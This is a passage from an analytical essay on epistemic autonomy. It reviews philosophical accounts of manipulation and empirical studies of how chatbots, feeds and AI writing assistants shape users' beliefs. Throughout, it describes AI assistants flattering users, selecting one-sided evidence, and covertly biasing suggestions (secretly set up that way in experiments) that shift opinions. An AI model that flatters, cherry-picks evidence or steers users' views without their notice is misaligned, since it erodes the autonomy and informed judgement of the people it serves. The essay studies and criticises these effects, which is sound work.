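2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The salesman appeals to the buyer's pride because that sells cars, and he would do so whether or not it told the buyer anything about the car. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" made people imagine someone lazy, and a manipulator may plan every detail. He doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. For example, parents manipulate small children who can't yet follow the reasons.

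A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing the incentives much. For instance, more people save for retirement if saving is the default. Neil Levy's *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* argues that most nudges give people reasons, though people may not consciously recognise them as such. If he is right, it is harder to say which influences bypass reasoning, because both critics and supporters of nudges usually assume that nudges do.

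Levy's hardest example is the small advantage that candidates get from appearing first on a ballot paper. The order is alphabetical or random, so it isn't evidence of who is best. But Levy suggests that voters take the first name as a kind of recommendation, and following recommendations is usually sensible, though it misleads them here. He also discusses a study in which 54% of lung specialists ordered a scan for a patient when asked whether to order one, but only 29% cancelled the scan when told that another doctor had already ordered it. Critics called this an irrational bias towards leaving things as they are, and Levy replies that another doctor's opinion is evidence.

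Levy is persuasive about the doctors, but the ballot paper is different because nobody recommended the first candidate. He can say that the voters' minds were working as they should, and that may be right, but the voters still responded to something that wasn't evidence. He accepts that people can use nudges to undermine autonomy, for example by setting bad defaults, and says that these nudges work by supplying bad reasons. The bad reason in a nudge is unstated, which makes it harder to examine than one given in an argument.

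*Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes subliminal messages that lead a bar's customers to believe it sells hot pretzels, without knowing why they believe it. If the customers respond to such messages reliably, we might say they know that the bar sells pretzels. Their belief may be well founded even though the influence is completely hidden, so we can't tell from secrecy alone whether someone has lost touch with the truth.

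### Style, flattery and repetition

Readers can see that a draft is fluent but often don't notice how the fluency affects them. Mara can admire the prose without realising that it has made her surer about scores. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, this is manipulation only if someone exploits the weakness, and a company that trains its assistant to write clearly may not be exploiting anything. On Klenk's account, it depends on how the company chose the style. If it wanted readers to follow the arguments, it cared about revealing reasons. If it tried several styles and kept whichever won the most agreement, it manipulated readers, even if that style was also the clearest. Levy could point out that people who explain a subject well often understand it, so fluency in a colleague is some evidence of competence. It is much weaker evidence in a system that writes just as smoothly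 when it is wrong.

Flattery is often easier to notice. If the assistant tells Mara that only an experienced teacher would have asked such a perceptive question, she may roll her eyes and still be more receptive to what it says next. If she understands how the compliment is affecting her, the definition that requires secrecy doesn't cover her case. Klenk's does, provided the company rewards the assistant for whatever keeps users agreeable. His definition is better here, since seeing through a compliment doesn't always stop it from working. Levy's defence of nudges would be hard to extend to this case, because an assistant that praises everybody gives Mara no reason to trust her own judgement. Praise from a discerning critic might give her some reason, but it still wouldn't be evidence about test scores.

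Repeated claims are stronger evidence when they are independent. Ten teachers who each discover that scores are misleading in their own schools provide much more evidence than one teacher who says so ten times. People may find a claim more believable because it is familiar, without remembering that they always heard it from the same source. This habit too is reasonable in some settings and misleading in others. It would mislead the school board if one assistant had drafted all ten teachers' letters, even though nobody repeated anything on purpose.

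That last case involves no manipulator. Klenk says his account covers manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. Someone asking about epistemic autonomy has to start with the person who holds the belief. The board's confidence is partly unreasoned whether or not a company planned it, and Mara may be reasoning well about a draft that somebody designed to manipulate her.

### Selected evidence

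A true but one-sided argument is much harder to judge, because the reader may assess it perfectly. Everything an assistant tells Mara might be accurate and relevant, without flattery or exaggeration, and she might weigh each point as carefully as anyone could. But if it gives her only the points against testing, somebody else has settled her conclusion, even though she reasons at every step.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the standing of 20 schools depends on their test scores. In some, scores rose but pupils' other work got no better, which supports Mara's claim that scores stop measuring what pupils know. In the others, both improved, which counts against it. Each school has a two-thirds chance of being a supporting case if the claim is true and a one-third chance if it is false, so each supporting case doubles the odds on the claim and each opposing case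 halves them.

Mara starts out 50% confident in the claim. The assistant describes five schools that support it, all of them real. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds double five times to 32 to 1, or about 97%. But ten of the 20 schools support the claim and ten oppose it, so someone who saw them all would still be at 50%. If Mara knew that the assistant had searched all 20 for supporting cases and shown her the first five, her confidence should rise only to about 54%, because the assistant would very probably have found five even if the claim were false.

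She judged all five schools correctly. Her only mistake was assuming that the assistant would have shown her any schools that pointed the other way, and she may never have thought about that. She could list her reasons and explain why each one matters. If two of the reports turned out to be false, she would become less sure. A test that compared her response to good and bad arguments would find nothing wrong.

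The three theories give different answers about whether Mara was manipulated. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. The omission is hidden, and the weakness might be Mara's trust that a helpful source has mentioned the main points. For Klenk, the answer depends on why the assistant's makers chose those points. A company paid to turn teachers against testing might use sound arguments only because they persuade, and it would then be manipulating Mara with good reasons. A sincere campaigner who gives the same five cases to show why he opposes testing isn't manipulating anybody, because he aims to reveal his reasons. Mara ends up with the same belief on the same evidence in both cases. On Levy's view, she has received good reasons.

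Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, comes closest to describing what has happened to Mara. He argues that people can reason well while someone nudges them, and that this creates a distinct worry because the nudge's designer can rely on their good reasoning to take them where the designer wants. The designer uses one part of their autonomy, their ability to guide themselves, to undermine other parts. A more careless reader than Mara would be harder to steer this way, because nobody could predict what that reader would make of the evidence.

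But everybody who informs others selects what to include. A biology teacher with thirty lessons doesn't use any of them to present the case against evolution, and a newspaper editor chooses which stories go on the front page. Selection, like getting an idea from someone else, is too common to be a loss of autonomy by itself.

The important question seems to be whether the selection would have changed if the evidence had been different. The biology teacher's lessons are one-sided because the evidence is. If the fossils had supported a different conclusion, biologists would have noticed and she would be teaching that instead. The assistant in the example would have shown Mara five schools that supported her claim even if the other 15 had all counted against it. A defence barrister selects in this way too, but the jurors know it and also hear from the prosecution, whereas Mara hears the opposing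 case only if she asks for it.

It also matters how easily people can reach what the selection left out. A search engine puts some pages first, but the user can scroll down. A feed leaves out posts that its user never learns about, though she can visit an account directly if she knows it exists. An assistant often gives a single answer, with no second page. A writing assistant that suggests arguments for only one side can affect what its user says as well as what she reads. But an assistant will usually argue the opposite case if asked, which few newspapers will do.

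So Mara's belief is a reasoned belief, even though she has lost some control over what she believes. Whether a belief is reasoned depends on how a person responds to the considerations she has, not on how she came to have those and no others. Mara is partly at fault if she had reason to suspect how those considerations were selected and didn't look further. If she had no reason for suspicion, she managed her beliefs about as well as anyone could.

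### Experiments on feeds

Researchers have tested the effects of selection on social media, though the content selected for feeds isn't limited to sound arguments. In the first large experiment, during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change altered the political content that people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation (Guess and colleagues, 2023, reviewed in Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*).

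Everyone in that comparison had already been using the algorithmic feed, so Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one limited to accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

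The table gives the average effect of assigning people to switch rather than stay where they were. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another on each outcome. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
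| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These effects are small, but they took only seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations of Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties didn't change. A small sample can't easily explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since that comparison included three times as many people.

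The team also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects went in only one direction because of the accounts people chose to follow. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts and so kept seeing their posts. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. If this is right, users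 had adopted the algorithm's past selections as their own. Someone who looked only at a user's chronological feed would just see posts from accounts she had chosen to follow.

The explanation isn't certain. Participants had picked their original feeds themselves, and those who preferred the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the groups might have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control. The shifts seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to be sure. The study covers one platform in one summer, a year before the platform's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump.

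Other experiments suggest that the result depends on what researchers change. A different team used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down in X's algorithmic feed, which affected how people felt about the other party. Studies of search engines have found that the order of results can influence political beliefs. But studies of Google and YouTube found little evidence that they put people in filter bubbles, where they see only views they agree with. Further research on Meta's platforms found that seeing mostly like-minded posts made no difference to attitudes. In a 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. This fits the idea that most of an algorithm's influence remains when people only switch it off, because they still follow the same accounts.

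None of this shows how the posts changed anyone's mind. A user who moved towards conservative priorities might have read good new arguments about inflation, or she might have grown used to hearing angry people agree with each other. The researchers measured what people saw and what they thought afterwards, but didn't test whether the new opinions rested on reasons. Participants had to select the feed themselves, so they knew an algorithm was choosing their posts. That knowledge didn't prevent the effect, though they may not have known which way the feed leaned.

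The results also matter for the design of studies on chatbots. If researchers took an assistant away from people who use it every day and their opinions didn't change, that wouldn't show that the assistant had never influenced them. If the school cancelled its subscription tomorrow, Mara would still oppose testing, and two colleagues in the staff room would still agree with her.

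## Letting an AI settle what one believes

Mara got her view of testing from the assistant, acted on it by sending the letter, and still holds it now that the conversation is over. This makes it an offloaded belief under the definition Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) propose in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*.

They start from cognitive offloading, the everyday habit of using one's surroundings to save mental effort, as when someone keeps her passwords on a computer instead of memorising them. Belief offloading is using something outside oneself to form, maintain or revise a belief, intentionally or not. They consider it more serious because a belief guides what a person does next and, unlike a password, is something other people can ask her to answer for.

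### The three conditions

An interaction between a person and an AI system counts as belief offloading, on their definition, if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. *Dependence.* The system's output helps cause the person to accept a claim. She doesn't merely look the claim up. The way the system framed, combined or recommended things is part of why she accepts it.
2. *Commitment or action.* She goes on to endorse the claim, reason from it or act on it.
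3. *Sustained conformity.* Her later reasoning and actions stay in line with what the system first told her.

In Guingrich and her co-authors' main example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. He keeps shopping there, and in time other people see him as posh and he begins to see himself that way. Without the suggestion, he might have picked ALDI, a cheaper chain that suits his outlook and is where most of his friends shop. They contrast him with a user who asks for a nearby shop with good prices and good products. The chatbot tells this user that Waitrose is closest but more expensive than ALDI, and he chooses ALDI. They say he offloaded only the search to the chatbot and made the decision himself.

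Yet the ALDI shopper seems to meet the conditions too. He believes ALDI is cheaper because the chatbot compared the two shops, he acts on that belief, and he may keep doing so for years. It is less clear what the Waitrose shopper came to believe. He picked up a habit, and any belief that Waitrose was the shop for him may have come later, from shopping there. The conditions leave out the main difference between the two men, which is that the ALDI shopper told the chatbot what he wanted from a shop, while the Waitrose shopper let it decide what mattered.

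Sustained conformity has a different problem, which is that it can exclude people who rely heavily on a chatbot for their opinions. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about immigration every week and adopts whatever it says. He leaves forming and revising his opinion almost entirely to the chatbot. But if an update changes its answers, his opinion changes too and no longer matches what he first heard, so he fails the condition. Guingrich and colleagues are also unsure how important the condition is. They first require all three conditions, but then write that an episode may already qualify once it meets the first two, and that offloading comes in degrees. It is probably best to treat the conditions as signs of offloading rather than as a strict definition.

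These three symptoms also occur in learning. The Mara who checked the argument shows all of them, and so does a student who learns a proof from a chatbot and uses it for years. A later distinction in the paper works better. A person *delegates* if she leaves the research to the AI but keeps the final say. She *offloads* if she accepts a claim mainly because the system endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the system keeps affirming it. By this narrower definition, only the tired Mara offloaded her belief.

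### Is this different from taking someone's word?

Guingrich and colleagues claim that the dependence condition separates belief offloading from ordinary testimony, in which a person believes something because somebody told her. They say an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the user would not have managed alone, rather than only transmitting a belief that someone already holds.

Much human testimony also involves synthesis. A doctor uses a scan, a blood test and her patient's account of his holiday to reach a diagnosis that nobody had thought of before and that he could never have worked out himself. He believes it because of how she combined the evidence. Mara's colleagues depended on her in this way too, since she had rebuilt the argument around her poetry unit. But an AI system sometimes passes on information without synthesising anything, as when Mara asks when the government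 introduced a particular test and the assistant repeats the date from an official web page.

The condition distinguishes new claims from relayed ones, but both kinds can come from people or machines. The paper's general definition covers offloading beliefs onto "tools, agents, or institutions", which presumably include doctors and churches.

A patient who accepts everything his doctor says defers just as much as a user who accepts everything a chatbot says. The sources differ, since the doctor believes her diagnosis and her patient can complain or sue if she was careless, whereas perhaps nobody ever believed the chatbot's new paragraph. But we can't tell from that difference whether the listener thought about what he heard.

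### Effects on connected beliefs

An offloaded belief can change other beliefs that the AI never mentioned. Guingrich and colleagues use a model by Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in which beliefs, evidence and perceived norms form a network with strong and weak ties. Changing a belief that has many strong ties will affect more of the network than changing an isolated one.

In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot for help wording a complaint to a romantic partner. The chatbot helps, and adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user then starts an argument, assuming that the partner lacks respect, interprets later incidents in the same way, and forms further beliefs about the partner. Mara might similarly go from distrusting scores to distrusting the head teacher who was praised for raising them. If she later gave up her belief about scores, she might still have a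 low opinion of the head teacher.

The effect can be larger if the offloaded belief is about whom to trust. Someone might take a chatbot's word for which news sources are reliable and then believe those sources. She could owe the chatbot many of her political opinions without having discussed politics with it, and a researcher who compared her opinions with her chat history would find no connection. However, the paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

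### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, use "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation when someone reads an answer. The reader gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

They begin by contrasting a search engine's list of documents with a chatbot's single answer, which hides the disagreements between its sources. The user can still evaluate the answer but no longer has to, and they think this is dangerous even when the answer is right.

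They also argue from how language models work. A model repeatedly picks a likely next piece of text given the text so far, which they compare to a random walk through a network of words. In their view, this procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones, which would explain why wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones.

This description of current systems is contentious. Even if it is right, people can reasonably believe the output of a system with a good record, as they believe the reading on a good thermometer. The point about fluency matters more, because a reader who judges answers by how they sound will do no better than one who accepts everything.

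Epistemia can occur without offloading, as when a person reads an answer, feels that she understands the subject, and forgets it within the hour. Offloading can also occur without the feeling of knowing. Someone might admit that he has no idea about pensions and just goes by what the chatbot says, aware that he hasn't judged the matter himself.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people follow an AI when it is wrong. They define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding one's own intuition and deliberation, and distinguish it from using a tool strategically to help one think.

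The participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation in both cases.

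| | Working alone | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers on all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

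The 79.8% figure leaves out the puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If we count those, people asked the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong. The 79.8% also includes people who would have given the same answer unaided. There were probably many of them, since the chatbot made the mistake that each puzzle invites, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

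The fall in correct answers, 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles, is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, its wrong answers lowered their share of correct answers by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). This is a large effect, but only about a third of what the 79.8% figure might suggest.

These results also don't show how much anyone thought. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which happened in 73.2% of the relevant cases across their three experiments. Some of these people may have worked through the explanation and found it convincing, as people often do with the tempting answer to such puzzles.

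In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered scores but didn't reliably affect how well people told good advice from bad. In the third, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell whether they tried harder or learned that this chatbot made mistakes.

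### Saying "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had no recorded way to decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people could always say that they didn't know. The participants answered six hard questions about films, such as what colour the team's uniform is in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

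The team chose these questions because an AI would probably fail them. People rarely write about such small visual details, so language models have little text about them to learn from. The model that supplied the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Three stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash) all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others.

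In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prewritten wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
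| 3: on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4: shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, with no money at stake, AI access cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how sure people need to be before they answer. The confidence ratings point to a simpler explanation, which is that the AI seems to have convinced people they knew the answer rather than making them willing to answer without knowing it. With equal gains and losses, answering pays only if one is more likely to be right than wrong. People who had the AI and played for money rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If we read that as a probability, they were right to answer, given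 what they believed. People without the AI averaged only 37.7 and still answered about four-fifths of the questions, so if anything they were the ones answering too readily. Averages can hide variation, though, so both may have happened.

The five experiments also didn't include wrong advice from a person, so they can't show that the effect is specific to AI. If a confident friend who loves films had told the participants that the uniform was green, most of them would probably have stopped saying "I don't know" as well. The results also can't be used to estimate how often AI misleads people in ordinary life, because the team picked questions that it gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say they wanted to isolate the effect of having an answer available, not to estimate how accurate AI is.

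### What people ask for in everyday use

People ask chatbots about their own problems more often than they ask film trivia questions designed to make the chatbot fail. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how people phrase questions about their lives. It classes a request as "oracle" use if the user asks the AI for an interpretation, judgement, decision or script, and it pairs each type with an alternative that leaves more of the work to the user.

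| What the user wants | Oracle request | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To understand herself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Asks for several ways to read the text |
| A judgement | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
| To choose what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Asks for ways to set fitness goals |
| To write something | Asks for an email requesting an extension | Asks for edits to her own draft |

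The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort about 68,000 public prompts into these eight types or "not applicable". Most came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, which covers 1,058 users in 2026. Personal questions of these types made up 18% of the analysed prompts in WildChat and 38% in ThoughtTrace. Over 90% of the requests for an interpretation or judgement were oracle requests, compared with roughly half of those about choosing or writing.

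The team also collected chat histories donated by 52 Americans, containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose over this period. People increasingly asked the AI to make decisions and interpret situations, and less often asked it to lay out options.

The trend was steady, with a correlation of 0.80 between time and the oracle share across three-month periods, but the correlation doesn't measure how large the increase was. The trends in WildChat were weaker. Requests for interpretation and for judgement both grew as a share of personal questions, but only requests for interpretation grew significantly as a share of all prompts. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the models and the people using them changed over the same years, so the figures can't isolate a change in users' habits.

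The donors were also an unusual group. The team accepted only people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. Of the 139 who qualified, 52 finished the study.

Machine labelling adds its own uncertainty. Two people checked the labels on 219 messages, and Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with a score of roughly 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but two careful readers still often disagree about a message's type. Constant errors wouldn't create a false trend, but a change in phrasing could. If people have become blunter as they got used to chatbots, and now type "what should I cook" where they once typed "what are some ideas for dinner", the labels will show more oracle use even if people still ignore the suggestions they don't like.

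This is a reason to be careful with the figure of over 90% too. Most people would ask a friend "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" rather than "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" The label describes how someone phrased the question, and she may still disagree with the answer.

Cheng and colleagues have some evidence that people treat chatbots differently from other people. They had 520 participants discuss a real decision with either an AI or someone they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed person. That person was really an AI playing a human, so its manner may explain some of the gap. Participants also thought they were talking to a stranger, so the result is weak evidence about how people talk to a sister or an old friend. In data from a separate three-week study,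 people made slightly more oracle requests to chatbots set to flatter or contradict them (about 5.5% of messages) than to a balanced one (4.4%). This suggests that companies can influence how much their users leave to the AI.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much larger study that looked for patterns of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations. Cheng and colleagues cite its finding that users can give higher ratings to disempowering conversations, such as those in which the AI writes a sensitive personal message word for word. Companies that train their models on such ratings may be rewarding behavior they would want to discourage.

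A sample of that size can reveal patterns too rare to appear in 52 people's histories, but machine labelling is least reliable for rare patterns. In an invented example, one conversation in 1,000 shows a harmful pattern, and a classifier catches all of these but also wrongly flags one in 200 of the others. In 1.5 million conversations, it would flag about 9,000, of which only 1,500 would be real cases. Five in six flags would be wrong, even though the classifier labelled more than 99% of conversations correctly. Any rate for a rare pattern therefore depends on how often people have checked the flagged conversations.

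### When following the AI makes sense

These studies count how often people ask an AI or accept what it says. But as philosophical defenders of authority argue, it can be rational to believe a source more accurate than oneself, and someone who does so will accept nearly everything it says. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

The study's own results support the objection. In the first experiment, people who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, while people with the chatbot averaged about 51%, even though it was set to be wrong half the time. Someone who copied every chatbot answer would have scored about 50%, which is still better than working alone. The participants also had no reason to expect planted mistakes. If they had found ChatGPT reliable on such puzzles before, it was sensible to trust it again.

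Marcoccia and colleagues recognise that following AI advice is usually rational, and say they removed this complication by choosing questions that the AI gets wrong. But the participants did not know the questions had been chosen this way. They saw a tool that usually gets facts right, so it could still be sensible for them to trust its wrong answers.

Checking an AI's answers takes time and doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose a user who checks every answer corrects three in five of an assistant's mistakes but also wrongly rejects one in twenty of its correct answers. Checking raises her accuracy from 70% to about 85% if the assistant is right 70% of the time, but lowers it from 95% to about 93% if the assistant is right 95% of the time.

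A high rate of accepting an AI's advice doesn't by itself show a loss of autonomy, and a low rate doesn't show independence, since a person can reject good advice out of vanity.

Still, not all of the acceptance in these experiments looks like a considered policy. When Marcoccia and colleagues put a few cents at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, although the advice was no better. In the third experiment, they asked on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. Without the money, people evidently didn't bother to use some of their own doubts or knowledge. But the improvement was small, and a busy person may reasonably decide that a film question isn't worth the effort.

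The objection also holds only if the person has some reason to think the source is more accurate. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people can legitimately treat an AI as an authority on a task if they understand what it does and doesn't do. A researcher may let it summarise articles she has chosen if she knows that it hasn't checked whether they are true or looked for others, and if she compares the summary with the originals. They contrast chatbots with a washing machine that always underestimates how long it will take. Its owner sees when it finishes and soon learns to add ten minutes, but a chatbot's user often never finds out whether the answer was right.

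Requiring every user to understand the technology may be too much, since a good track record could be reason enough to trust it. But someone has to have kept that record, and the tired Mara knew of none, so the objection doesn't apply to her.

An AI's track record helps least with the personal questions that Cheng's team studied. The question of whether a woman's text message means she is upset has an answer, and an AI might guess it better than her anxious boyfriend, even though he knows her and the AI doesn't. Whether he should leave her depends partly on what he wants from his life. An AI could still predict some of the consequences, or notice that he has complained about the same thing every month since March. But nobody has a record of how often an AI's advice to leave was right, and it isn't clear what would count as right.

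Anyone with a policy of relying on an AI also needs some idea of how much they rely on it. Before seeing the analysis of their messages, the 52 donors ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, they ranked asking AI to make decisions fourth, when it was first. After seeing the analysis, 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted to, and 23 said they used it more than they wanted to. One of them wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

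## Influence that people do not notice

The donors who misjudged how much they used AI could look back at their messages and correct themselves. It is harder for people to tell how an assistant has affected their opinions, because they have no record of what they would have thought without it. Since 2023, several research teams that include Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, have studied this by having people write with assistants that secretly favour one side of an argument.

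### The first co-writing experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for a second or two. They could accept the suggestion, ask for another or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media in one assisted group and against it in the other.

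Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as people without one to argue for the side it favoured. Convenience explains some of this, since people who rushed favoured the assistant's side most. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, and even people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences tended to favour its side.

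Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far in the other direction. Opinions shifted by around a fifth of a standard deviation and the writing by half, so on average people's posts leaned further towards the assistant's view than their own opinions did.

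Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. When it agreed with them, only 10% said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. When it disagreed, 30% said so, but more than half still called it balanced. Only 34% of those it agreed with and about 20% of those it disagreed with thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because stating an opinion beforehand can commit a person to it. The assistant had apparently shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been similar. Some participants probably remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it really was.

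An important gap in the experiment is that the control group saw no arguments, so the participants who wrote with the assistant might simply have learned something from its suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, since the posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence instead of drifting that way as the arguments piled up. But a good argument can also persuade someone straight away.

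### Standardised testing and four other issues

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* filled the gap. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment, published it in Science Advances in March 2026. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The team preregistered both, recording its plans before collecting the data. The study happens to begin with Mara's subject.

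In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote alone. Another had an autocomplete tool, running on GPT-3.5, that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the tool. Everyone then answered a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

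The survey used a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. On average, people who wrote with the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Nearly everyone who used it may have moved a little, or a quarter of them may have moved two points, from leaning against testing to leaning in favour, while the rest didn't move.

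The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the tool. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain their influence. This seems right, but the two groups may also have paid different amounts of attention. A reader can skim a list once, but the suggestions kept appearing at the cursor while people were trying to think.

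Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. These people chose to refuse, so they weren't a random sample. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who refused were probably more opposed to testing than average to begin with, which would make the tool's effect on them look smaller than it was.

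The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The tool now ran on GPT-4. When one participant typed "In my view", the tool completed the sentence by adding that the death penalty should be illegal in America because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the tool moved from their earlier opinions towards the position its text supported, while the control group didn't move.

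About three-quarters of the people who used the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Most of these denials would be correct if only a quarter of the users accounted for the whole shift. A better test of self-knowledge would check whether the people who denied being influenced had moved less than those who admitted it.

The team told some participants beforehand that the suggestions were biased, and told others straight afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted any less. Naaman told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that she had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have reduced the influence of misinformation.

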